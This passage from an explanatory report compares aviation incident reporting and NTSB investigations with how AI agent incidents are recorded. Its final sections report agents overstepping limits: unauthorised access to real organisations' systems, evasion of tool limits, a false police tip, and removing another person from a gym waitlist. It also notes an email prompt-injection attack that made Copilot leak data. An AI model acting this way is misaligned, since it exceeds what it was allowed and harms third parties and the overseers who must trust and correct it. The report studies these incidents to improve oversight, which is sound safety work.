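NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that ASRS does not verify or validate reports. The FAA adds that the reports represent what reporters say they saw or experienced. For the same reasons as with drug reports, the number of reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

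Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can show the minimum number of times a problem occurred. In a passage that Wikipedia quotes, ASRS points to 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994. It argues that at least that many overshoots must have happened, and that a minimum is often all a decision-maker needs to see that a problem exists. The argument holds as long as most of the reports are accurate and analysts have matched the duplicates.

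The narratives are useful because they can explain why a trained crew did something that looks like an obvious mistake. NASA says ASRS contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA also says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Flight-data monitoring

Pilots can only report what they notice. Airlines fill part of this gap with flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programmes, which collect data from aircraft recorders and search it for signs of trouble, such as warnings from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a prompt to look for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

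Airlines also send data to a shared national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The non-profit MITRE Corporation removes identifying details and combines the data with radar records and safety reports. By 2024 the programme had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and held aircraft data from over 32 million flights.

Because these programmes also record uneventful flights, analysts can calculate rates. The programmes still depend on what the equipment stores, and only about 42% of flights in the programme record traffic advisories. Position records also don't show whether two crews had seen each other and were keeping a safe distance by eye, so analysts need the crews' accounts to find that out.

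### How the NTSB reaches a probable cause

After an accident, operators must notify the NTSB, which is legally required to investigate accidents involving American civil aircraft. Its investigators work in specialist groups to gather evidence, including the flight-data and cockpit voice recordings. The investigation of the January 2025 collision near Washington had 13 groups, covering subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026).

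The groups include people from the organisations under investigation. Under the party system, the NTSB asks airlines, manufacturers, unions and others for specialists who can help establish the facts. The FAA takes part by law, while lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. Parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on the final version at a public meeting.

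Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, rule out other explanations and consider what would have prevented the accident. In the Washington case, they ruled out fatigue, illness, weather and mechanical failure of either aircraft. The board then separates the probable cause, which can have several parts, from contributing factors. It doesn't estimate how much each one mattered, so its finding is a reasoned judgement about one event, much like the causality assessment of a drug reaction.

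Critics of the party system argue that a manufacturer facing lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators away from its product. The manufacturer also sees evidence early, while victims' families are excluded from the investigative groups. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the system for the NTSB around 2000, recommended that the board use independent experts more. Defenders reply that few outsiders know an aircraft as well as the company that built it, and that parties with opposing interests can check each other. The law also keeps the board's conclusions on probable cause out of court, which reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to influence them.

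The Washington investigation supports the critics' concern. The NTSB says the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information that investigators had requested, or provided only part of it. Some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one would speak to investigators only after retiring. The NTSB also needed approval from the ASIAS executive board to access the programme's data, under a 2012 agreement that restricted what the NTSB could request and publish.

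### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Washington National from the south. About five minutes before the plane collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, the controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. This took the plane across the Potomac and over Route 4, a helicopter route along the east bank, where the Black Hawk was flying south.

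The route's maximum altitude was 200 ft. A helicopter over the riverbank at that altitude would have been about 75 ft below an aircraft on the normal approach to runway 33. The Black Hawk was higher, probably because its altimeters read about 100 ft too low. Its instructor pilot twice told the controller that the crew had the airliner in sight and would keep clear visually, but had probably mistaken other lights for the airliner's. Seconds before the collision, a brief press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocked the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner. The aircraft collided at about 278 ft, and all 67 people on board died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

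#### What was already on record

The NTSB searched the existing databases for earlier close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Events | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar, less than 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 200 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 (included in the 15,214) | FAA, ASIAS |
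| Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
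| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

One event can appear in several rows, so adding the numbers together could count it more than once. The 15,214 encounters were 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights in that period. In many of them, the pilots may have been keeping their aircraft apart by sight, as the rules allowed.

ASRS received fewer than one report a year, while radar recorded 390 encounters a month. Radar showed how often aircraft came close, but one pilot's report suggested how visual separation could fail, which radar could not show. The pilot reported that, during a landing on runway 33, a helicopter confirmed it had the aeroplane in sight and then seemed to turn into its path.

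#### Why the warnings did not lead to action

Some controllers at the airport had recognised the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members remembered no formal answer, and the NTSB found no paperwork. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its rules reserved hotspots for movements on the ground.

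The FAA had the most data but no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and classified none of the events as a near midair collision. Another radar system could have shown that about half of the helicopters on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point, but the FAA used it mainly to study efficiency. The FAA was supposed to review the helicopter chart every year but could not document that it had.

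TCAS doesn't issue resolution advisories close to the ground, where the aircraft collided, so Washington National's low rate of these instructions was poor evidence of safety on the final approach. The airport had 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports, which would have looked reassuring in an ordinary comparison.

PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and its own TCAS data, but it had no access to the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft came to each other. The Army had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters. Defence policy required such monitoring, but the programme had no funding. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Helicopter crews often didn't know that they had set off a warning in an airliner, because nobody had to tell them.

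The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The 85 close calls in pilots' reports were among 16,116 reports about the airport, and the 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. Investigators searched after the accident, when they knew which combination to look for. The response to the controllers' proposals is harder to excuse, because the controllers had named the route and the runway years earlier.

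#### What has changed

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to keep helicopters off that part of Route 4 while runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts, and it later abolished the whole route. It also audited helicopter charts across the country and set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for updating them. It promised a separate analysis of Washington's airspace but, as far as the NTSB knew, had not finished it by January 2026.

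The Army has made its near-miss database easier to use for aviation reports, and the FAA is combining its safety management systems into one. The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report. It asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters, and the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. It also asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss or TCAS resolution advisory while the relevant data still exist. One helicopter operator had already changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft were triggering these advisories.

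## How does an aviation incident become a simulator scenario or a rule?

An accident investigation can establish what one crew did, but it can't directly show whether another choice would have saved the aircraft or whether other crews would make the same mistake. Testing either question in a real aircraft would be too dangerous, so much of the follow-up takes place in flight simulators. Investigators use them to test what could have happened, researchers run experiments in them, and airlines use them to train pilots with scenarios drawn from real events.

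### Could US Airways flight 1549 have reached a runway?

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if the aircraft fell short.

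In April 2009 the NTSB tested this judgement at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse, with specialists from Airbus, the airline, the pilots' union and the French investigation agency. They programmed a simulator with the weather, weight and flight path of the accident, and pilots tried to glide to LaGuardia or to Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. The team discarded 5 of the 20 attempts because of poor data or simulator faults. The other 15 went as follows:

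| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 (53%) |

The pilots who succeeded had turned towards the runway immediately. They knew the engines would fail, and the investigators had briefed them fully on the manoeuvre. The real crew first had to work out what had happened and decide what to do. To allow for this, the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and that attempt failed.

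CBS News reported that the aircraft would barely have made it back to LaGuardia if it had turned immediately, and that Sullenberger would have had almost no time to assess the situation. Whether the aircraft could have returned depends mainly on how long a crew needs to understand that both engines have failed.

The investigators made only one attempt with the delay. It failed, but this is weak evidence because almost half of the attempts without it failed too. The flight recorder data are stronger evidence. After reaching its highest point of about 3,060 ft, the real aircraft lost about 1,400 ft in 40 seconds. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the people on board the best chance of survival, and the Flight Safety Foundation quotes this conclusion in its summary of the report.

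The team also tested the ditching itself. Airbus had certified the A320's structure for a very shallow descent onto water, about 0.5 degrees. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, much like the 3.4 degrees of the real flight. The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow until it settled. These runs showed that the certification assumed a landing most pilots could not achieve even with a briefing, a problem that was not limited to flight 1549.

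### NASA's experiment with Boeing 747 crews

The NTSB reconstructed a particular accident, but a researcher can also invent a flight and watch how different crews handle it. H. P. Ruffell Smith did this at NASA and published the results in 1979 as *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*. Eighteen volunteer crews of three flew a fairly routine leg from Washington to New York in a simulated Boeing 747, then set off for London. On the second leg, an engine problem forced them to shut the engine down and change their plans, and they also had to deal with other faults and bad weather. Observers noted their errors, and instruments recorded their heart rates and the aircraft's movements.

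The crews faced the same problems, but some made far more errors than others. On average, crews made more errors when the workload was higher. This increase was not related to the rise in heart rate, a physical sign of stress, but it was associated with measures of vigilance and with the number of days since a pilot's last flight. Every crew flew the easy leg first, so tiredness could also explain part of the difference between the legs.

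In *Issues Related to Line-Oriented Flight Training*, his opening talk at a 1981 workshop, John Lauber describes how the study team he worked on tried to make the simulation feel real. The team played background radio calls recorded on similar trips, and some pilots asked whether a call was for them. A jolt from the simulator's motion system imitated a clumsy tug driver pushing the aircraft back from the gate. The busy departure was followed by a long climb in which very little happened.

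Lauber recalls that a large share of the errors appeared to stem from problems with resource management, which means using everything available to a crew, including one another. One captain had always believed that he should take the controls in an emergency. In the simulator he learned that it can be better to let the co-pilot fly while the captain attends to more pressing matters. Ruffell Smith recommended special training in these skills, with simulations of whole flights.

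Clay Foushee and Karen Manos later studied cockpit recordings from the experiment. Crews who exchanged more information about the state of the flight tended to make fewer errors. Communication may have prevented mistakes, or crews who were coping well may have had more time to talk.

#### From the experiment to crew resource management

The experiment was one of several sources for what became crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to communicate, share work and question one another's decisions. In AeroSafety World's *In Appreciation of Bob Helmreich and Bryan Wyness* (2012), Lauber says that NASA's researchers had also analysed accident reports and a limited amount of incident data, and came to think that many errors were made by crews who had the necessary technical knowledge.

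This view gained support in 1978, when a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while its crew worked on a landing-gear problem. The NTSB criticised the captain for not taking in what his juniors told him, and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough. NASA held a workshop on resource management in June 1979, and United started the first comprehensive American training programme in 1981, according to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999).

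Accidents are so rare that it is hard to prove the training prevents them. Suppose an airline could expect five accidents in a decade and has only two after it introduces CRM. Even if the training did nothing, chance would produce two or fewer about one time in eight. A Flight Safety Foundation article (1990) therefore rejects claims of success based on falling accident rates at individual airlines.

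Observers have instead sat in on ordinary flights, with no consequences for the pilots they watched. Helmreich and colleagues report that these audits showed crews changing their behaviour after training that included simulator sessions and regular refreshers. But some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school", and a small group has never accepted the ideas. At some airlines, attitudes slipped back over several years despite refresher training. Courses also worked less well when one airline bought them from another.

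### How airlines write a training scenario

NASA's volunteers had shown that an experiment could also serve as training. This led to line-oriented flight training, in which a full crew flies a realistic trip in real time. The instructor does not intervene during the flight and discusses it with the crew afterwards. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line Operational Simulations* (2015) distinguishes this from a line operational evaluation, which uses a similar scenario to test the crew.

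Scenario designers start from the skills they want crews to practise, both technical and teamwork. They look for incidents that called for those skills and divide the flight into "event sets". Each set has a trigger, supporting events and possibly distractions. The designers then set the level of difficulty, write the script and try it out.

The airline pilot's April 2024 report of a close call with a helicopter near Washington National airport could become a simulator scenario. The trigger could be a traffic warning late in the approach, and the distraction could be a last-minute runway change. The controller would not mention the helicopter. The designers would record whether the crew broke off the approach and how long they took to decide.

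Some problems are useful because their effects appear much later. In one scenario that Lauber watched, an electrical fault on a Boeing 727 also disabled the instrument that shows the position of the flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for landing. The crew dealt with the fault and flew on, but by the time they reached their destination they had forgotten that the instrument wasn't working. They decided that the flaps themselves had failed and switched to the back-up system. They realised that the flaps were fully down only when the captain noticed how much power the aircraft needed to stay in the air. If the scenario had ended after they dealt with the original fault, the crew would have appeared to handle it well.

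Recorded data can make a scenario more precise, but a recording alone isn't enough. Stacy, Picciano and colleagues explain that software can replay a flight from its recorder, while a pilot who wants to fly it differently needs a scenario that someone has rebuilt by hand. The simulator has to respond to choices the original crew never made. (Researchers face the same problem when they rebuild incidents with AI agents, as a later section describes.)

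The designer also has to limit the number of faults, because crews stop believing in a flight when too much goes wrong. An instructor's hint has a similar effect, because it reminds the crew that they are in a simulator. The FAA's *LOS Process Guide* adds that in evaluations, no pilot should struggle because they got a harder scenario than someone else.

#### Choosing scenarios from pooled data

Training based on memorable accidents may prepare crews for events that are very unlikely to happen again. Evidence-based training tries to avoid this by using a large pool of data to choose topics. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, led an analysis of about 3,000 reports on accidents and serious incidents, along with flight data, observations from ordinary flights and training results. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for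 aviation, published a manual based on this work in 2013.

For each generation of aircraft, the analysts judged how likely a threat was, how serious it could be and how far training could help. These judgements determine how often a topic comes up over a three-year programme. Pilots practise abandoning a landing and climbing away (a go-around) in every module, but may see other topics only once in three years. Each module begins with an evaluation, so instructors can use the later scenarios to work on weaknesses they saw.

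The method depends on judgement as well as data. A Flight Safety Foundation article quotes the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, as saying that many outcomes can be traced to skills such as leadership and communication, which are hard to quantify. Past events also provide no data on a fault that exists only in a new aircraft.

### When the simulator taught the wrong response

American Airlines developed its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in the 1990s after crashes in which pilots had lost control. In one simulator exercise, pilots were told they were flying behind a large jet. The simulated aircraft then rolled steeply and briefly did not respond to the pilot's attempts to stop the roll. Ordinary wake turbulence does not affect a large airliner this way.

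On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, left New York's Kennedy airport behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake. The first officer, who had taken the course, pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other several times within a few seconds. The aircraft swung from side to side until its tail fin broke off under about twice the greatest load its designers expected in service. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

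The NTSB concluded in 2004 that the first officer's pedal movements had been unnecessary and excessive. It named the A300's sensitive rudder controls and parts of American's training programme as contributing factors. The simulator exercise could have given him an exaggerated idea of a wake's effects and taught him to react aggressively. Because the simulator had suppressed his inputs, he could also have learned to expect a much weaker response than the real aircraft would give. The NTSB could not prove what he had been thinking. American put more of the blame on the aircraft's design, while Airbus stressed the training.

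In August 1997, Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the FAA had jointly written to American with concerns about the programme's emphasis on the rudder. They also pointed out that simulators are unreliable in extreme manoeuvres, for which the manufacturers have no flight data, but American kept the wake exercise.

### What makes a scenario informative

American's simulator had a convincing cockpit but did not accurately reproduce how the aircraft would respond, which was what the pilots were there to learn. In NASA's study, the voices on the background tapes did not match the voice of the controller who spoke to the crew, but this did little harm because the recorded calls still kept the crew busy. Realism therefore matters most in the features that could change what a crew decides or learns, and those features depend on the scenario's purpose.

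Surprise is often part of an incident. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots faced emergencies such as stalls both as familiar training exercises and when they did not expect them. Their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied much more. A pilot who passes a test with an announced stall may therefore have shown only that they know the practiced routine.

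The number of runs limits what a test can establish. With 8 successes in 15 attempts, the 95% interval for flight 1549's chance of reaching a runway after an immediate turn is about 30% to 75%, even if every attempt was independent. Even if 15 out of 15 crews cope with a failure, the true share of crews who wouldn't cope could still be as high as 18%. More runs narrow the range, but they can't correct a mistaken assumption, such as that the pilots would turn immediately.

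An outcome that everyone would measure the same way also helps. People can easily agree on whether an aircraft reached the runway, but counting errors, as NASA did, takes more judgement. Participants' opinions are a poor substitute, because pilots can enjoy a session and still come away with a bad habit. One of NASA's captains called the experiment the best training he had ever had, but nobody had measured what he learned.

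### Colgan Air 3407 and the rule on stall training

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot when its speed fell too low. The control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was nearing a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The correct response is to lower the nose. The captain instead pulled the column back, and kept pulling when an automatic device called a stick pusher pushed it forward to lower the nose. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

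The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause, but it also examined how airlines trained pilots to handle stalls. Pilots usually knew the exercise was coming and recovered at the first warning. Examiners wanted them to lose as little height as possible, which could encourage them to hold the nose up. Colgan's pilots had also not practised with the stick pusher in the simulator. The NTSB asked the FAA to require training in unexpected, fully developed stalls in which the autopilot disconnects.

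Simulators were an obstacle. Many could not reproduce an aircraft's behaviour beyond the first stages of a stall, so practising there risked repeating American's mistake. The NTSB therefore also asked for better simulator standards. It took ten years to get from the crash to the compliance date:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2009 | The aircraft crashes near Buffalo |
| 2 February 2010 | The NTSB adopts its report and recommendations |
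| 1 August 2010 | A new law orders the FAA to require stall and stick-pusher training |
| 20 May 2011 | The FAA publishes a revised proposal for its training rule |
| 6 August 2012 | The FAA issues guidance that puts lowering the nose ahead of saving height |
| 12 November 2013 | The FAA publishes the final training rule |
| 30 March 2016 | The FAA publishes simulator standards for full stalls |
| 12 March 2019 | Airlines must comply with the new stall-training requirements |

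The guidance let airlines change their training years before they had to. Without the law, the rule might have taken longer or never appeared.

Congress also made the FAA require most new airline first officers to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. Both Colgan pilots already had more than that, so this requirement would not have disqualified either of them. Supporters argue that experience makes pilots safer in general, and critics reply that the type of training matters more. The stall rule followed much more directly from the investigators' findings.

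### How the NTSB follows up its recommendations

The NTSB sends its safety recommendations in letters that set out the evidence behind them. The flight 1549 investigation produced 35 recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB Releases “Miracle” Report*. Several concerned emergency checklists. Airbus had designed its checklist for the loss of both engines for failures above 20,000 ft, and the flight 1549 crew had no time to get past the first of its three parts. The NTSB also noted that engines could signal a problem but not the type of damage behind it or what the pilots should do.

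Each recommendation has a number and a public status. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department, which includes the FAA. The Secretary must say whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal. NTSB staff then assess the reply. A recommendation can stay open with an acceptable or an unacceptable response, and later close as acceptable, as unacceptable, or because later events mean it no longer applies. The recipient may also satisfy the NTSB with a different solution to the same problem.

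The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says that recipients have acted favourably on over 80%. Such a figure depends on whether it includes open cases. If 60 of 100 recommendations had closed acceptably, 15 had closed unacceptably and 25 were still open, the acceptance rate would be 80% among closed cases but 60% overall. The figure also counts a reworded manual the same as a new rule, and a recommendation can close acceptably after a decade of delay.

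The NTSB cannot force the FAA to act. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the regulator without having to defend regulations of its own. The FAA has to consider costs and side effects, consult the public and write rules that will survive a court challenge.

The NTSB and the FAA have long disagreed about whether small children should fly on an adult's lap. On flight 1549, a mother handed her nine-month-old son to the man beside her, who had offered to brace him for the impact, and the child was unhurt. The NTSB wants children under two to have their own seats and restraints. The danger it had identified in the cabin was real, but the FAA decided in 2005 not to require this because it expected some families to drive instead of buying another ticket, and more children would then die on the roads.

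### The months between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The FAA can act much faster with an airworthiness directive, a binding order for a particular type of aircraft. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. In response, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

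The same fault had occurred on this aircraft the day before. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Their written report left out both this step and the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight, so the mechanics and the next crew didn't know how serious the problem had been.

On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the switches that had saved the earlier flight, but did not name MCAS. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing began work on new software.

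In a risk assessment dated 3 December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to about 4,800 aircraft. The congressional committee that released the assessment a year later said the analysts had already assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

Even this risk could look tolerable for a few months, because the estimated crashes were spread over decades. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 were in service during the following four and a half months, so by this estimate the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. This could have been chance, but it is more likely that the assessment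 overestimated how reliably pilots would respond.

The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel far enough to move the stabiliser back. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator before the aircraft entered service. The NTSB explained in September 2019 that the tests moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. In the two accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. The test pilots had faced one apparent problem, but the accident crews had to find the cause among several.

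The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after many other countries had, and allowed it to return to service in November 2020. The new software compares readings from two sensors and limits how often and how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Before flying the aircraft again, American airline pilots had to practise handling a runaway stabiliser and a false sensor reading in a simulator.

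## What do existing records of AI agent incidents contain, and what do they lack?

Records of AI agent incidents come from public registries, disclosures by the companies that build the models, a few outside investigations and some open experiments. There is no equivalent of the standard drug report or the aviation accident file. Most of the records are enough to establish that an event happened, but few give the details an assessor would need to judge its cause, and hardly any show how often the same agent faced the same situation without trouble.

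### Public registries

The AI Incident Database groups news stories and other public reports into one record per incident, with optional labels for harm, autonomy and possible causes. The OECD's monitor clusters news stories and records the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the place. One OECD entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Its AI-written summary attributes the access to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of this kind eight days after the entry's date.

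Kumar and colleagues found that neither resource requires its records to include what tools an agent had, what triggered the event or whether a safeguard held. They built the Agent Incident Registry to fill that gap. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, all disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads did not meet this requirement.

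A quotation proves that someone made a claim, but the claim may be wrong. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked them all with the curator's labels visible, so there is no kappa or other measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry separates realised harm, which affected a real party, from a demonstration that harm is possible. The Replit deletion counts as realised. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so that record counts as a demonstration. The split depends heavily on how an event came to light:

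| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to the vendor or the public by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The 92 failures with no adversary include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. Only 38 involve a generative AI system that acted by itself, and most of the others involve physical machines that don't use generative AI. Even so, these failures reveal a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases, and found that every case involves an attacker's hidden instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted.

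### Why 24% is not a risk

Generative agents acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on which incidents get recorded, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, or even how often their failures do. If researchers published 100 more demonstrations without victims, the share would drop to 19% with no change in how safe agents are.

The existing 24% share of records with realised harm is just as sensitive to who publishes. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Vendors with good disclosure programmes also contribute more records, while safeguards that work seldom lead to reports. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the 24% as a description of their collection.

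The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realised harm appears in 8% of records on systems that need a person's approval for important actions, and in 54% of records on fully autonomous ones. It is tempting to conclude that approval makes agents much safer. The next table splits the records by how the events came to light:

| Autonomy during the event | Realised harm, all records | Attacks and failures | Disclosed flaws and demonstrations |
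|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most attacks and failures involved harm (77% for semi-autonomous systems and more for the others), while disclosed flaws and demonstrations almost never did. The fully autonomous group has a high share of records involving harm mainly because 33 of its 59 records are attacks or failures, compared with 2 of 25 in the approval-gated group. The way an event reached the public therefore confounds the comparison, because it is linked to both autonomy and harm.

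The table doesn't show that approval is useless either. If approval prevented most disasters, approval-gated systems would produce few real failures, and the registry would look much as it does now. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often people used each kind of system, or test the same system with and without approval.

For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. The agent's exact tool access is unknown in all 487.

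### What developers disclose

Developers have logs that a registry's curators never see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or a fee to reach restricted data
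- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a homicide tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal.

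Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. NASA also removes names from pilots' reports, but it keeps the account of what happened, which is the part other people can learn from. Readers therefore lose more when a report omits the circumstances of an agent's action than when it omits the name of a website.

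Developers can also report how many logs they searched, which registries can't do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of an agent's actions and reasoning. The scan missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

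Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would give a misleading rate. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts had enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was wrongly told it was in a simulation without internet access. A useful denominator would be the number of runs under those conditions.

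### What Bouke's audit found missing

Bouke checked 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents, all published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary use. The others came from evaluations, training or internal tests. Bouke required a primary source, such as a report by the developer or a regulator, and people who have trouble with their own agents rarely write one.

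Bouke's list misses a case that Lu and Bengio (2026) retell in *AI Safety* from an Australian news report. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man asked it to undo this, but it couldn't.

Even the developers' reports left out facts that matter for judging the cause:

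- Nine of the 22 did not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits.
- Five did not mention whether the agent stopped or asked for help.
- Only one revealed whether the agent had a way to stop.
- None gave the number of attempts that the environment blocked before one succeeded.

The report that mentioned a way to stop was about the fourth Anthropic incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task. The command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times. If the report had recorded only the outcome, the model would have looked as if it had refused to stop.

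The records often lacked dates too, which would show how long a problem went unnoticed. In one case with full dates, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September.

A second reader independently answered three of Bouke's questions. The two readers agreed in only 55% of cases (kappa 0.33) on whether the task was possible within the agent's limits. When they disagreed, usually one inferred an answer and the other chose "unknown". Assessors of drug reactions have similar trouble judging alternative causes when a report contains too little information about them.

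#### Separating the agent from its environment

An agent oversteps its limits only if it tries to do so and the environment lets the attempt succeed. Bouke writes this as:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action at a given step, b is the probability that such an attempt succeeds, and e is the probability of an escape at that step. With invented numbers, two very different situations can give the same result:

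| Situation | a | b | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that often oversteps, well-secured environment | 20% | 5% | 1% |
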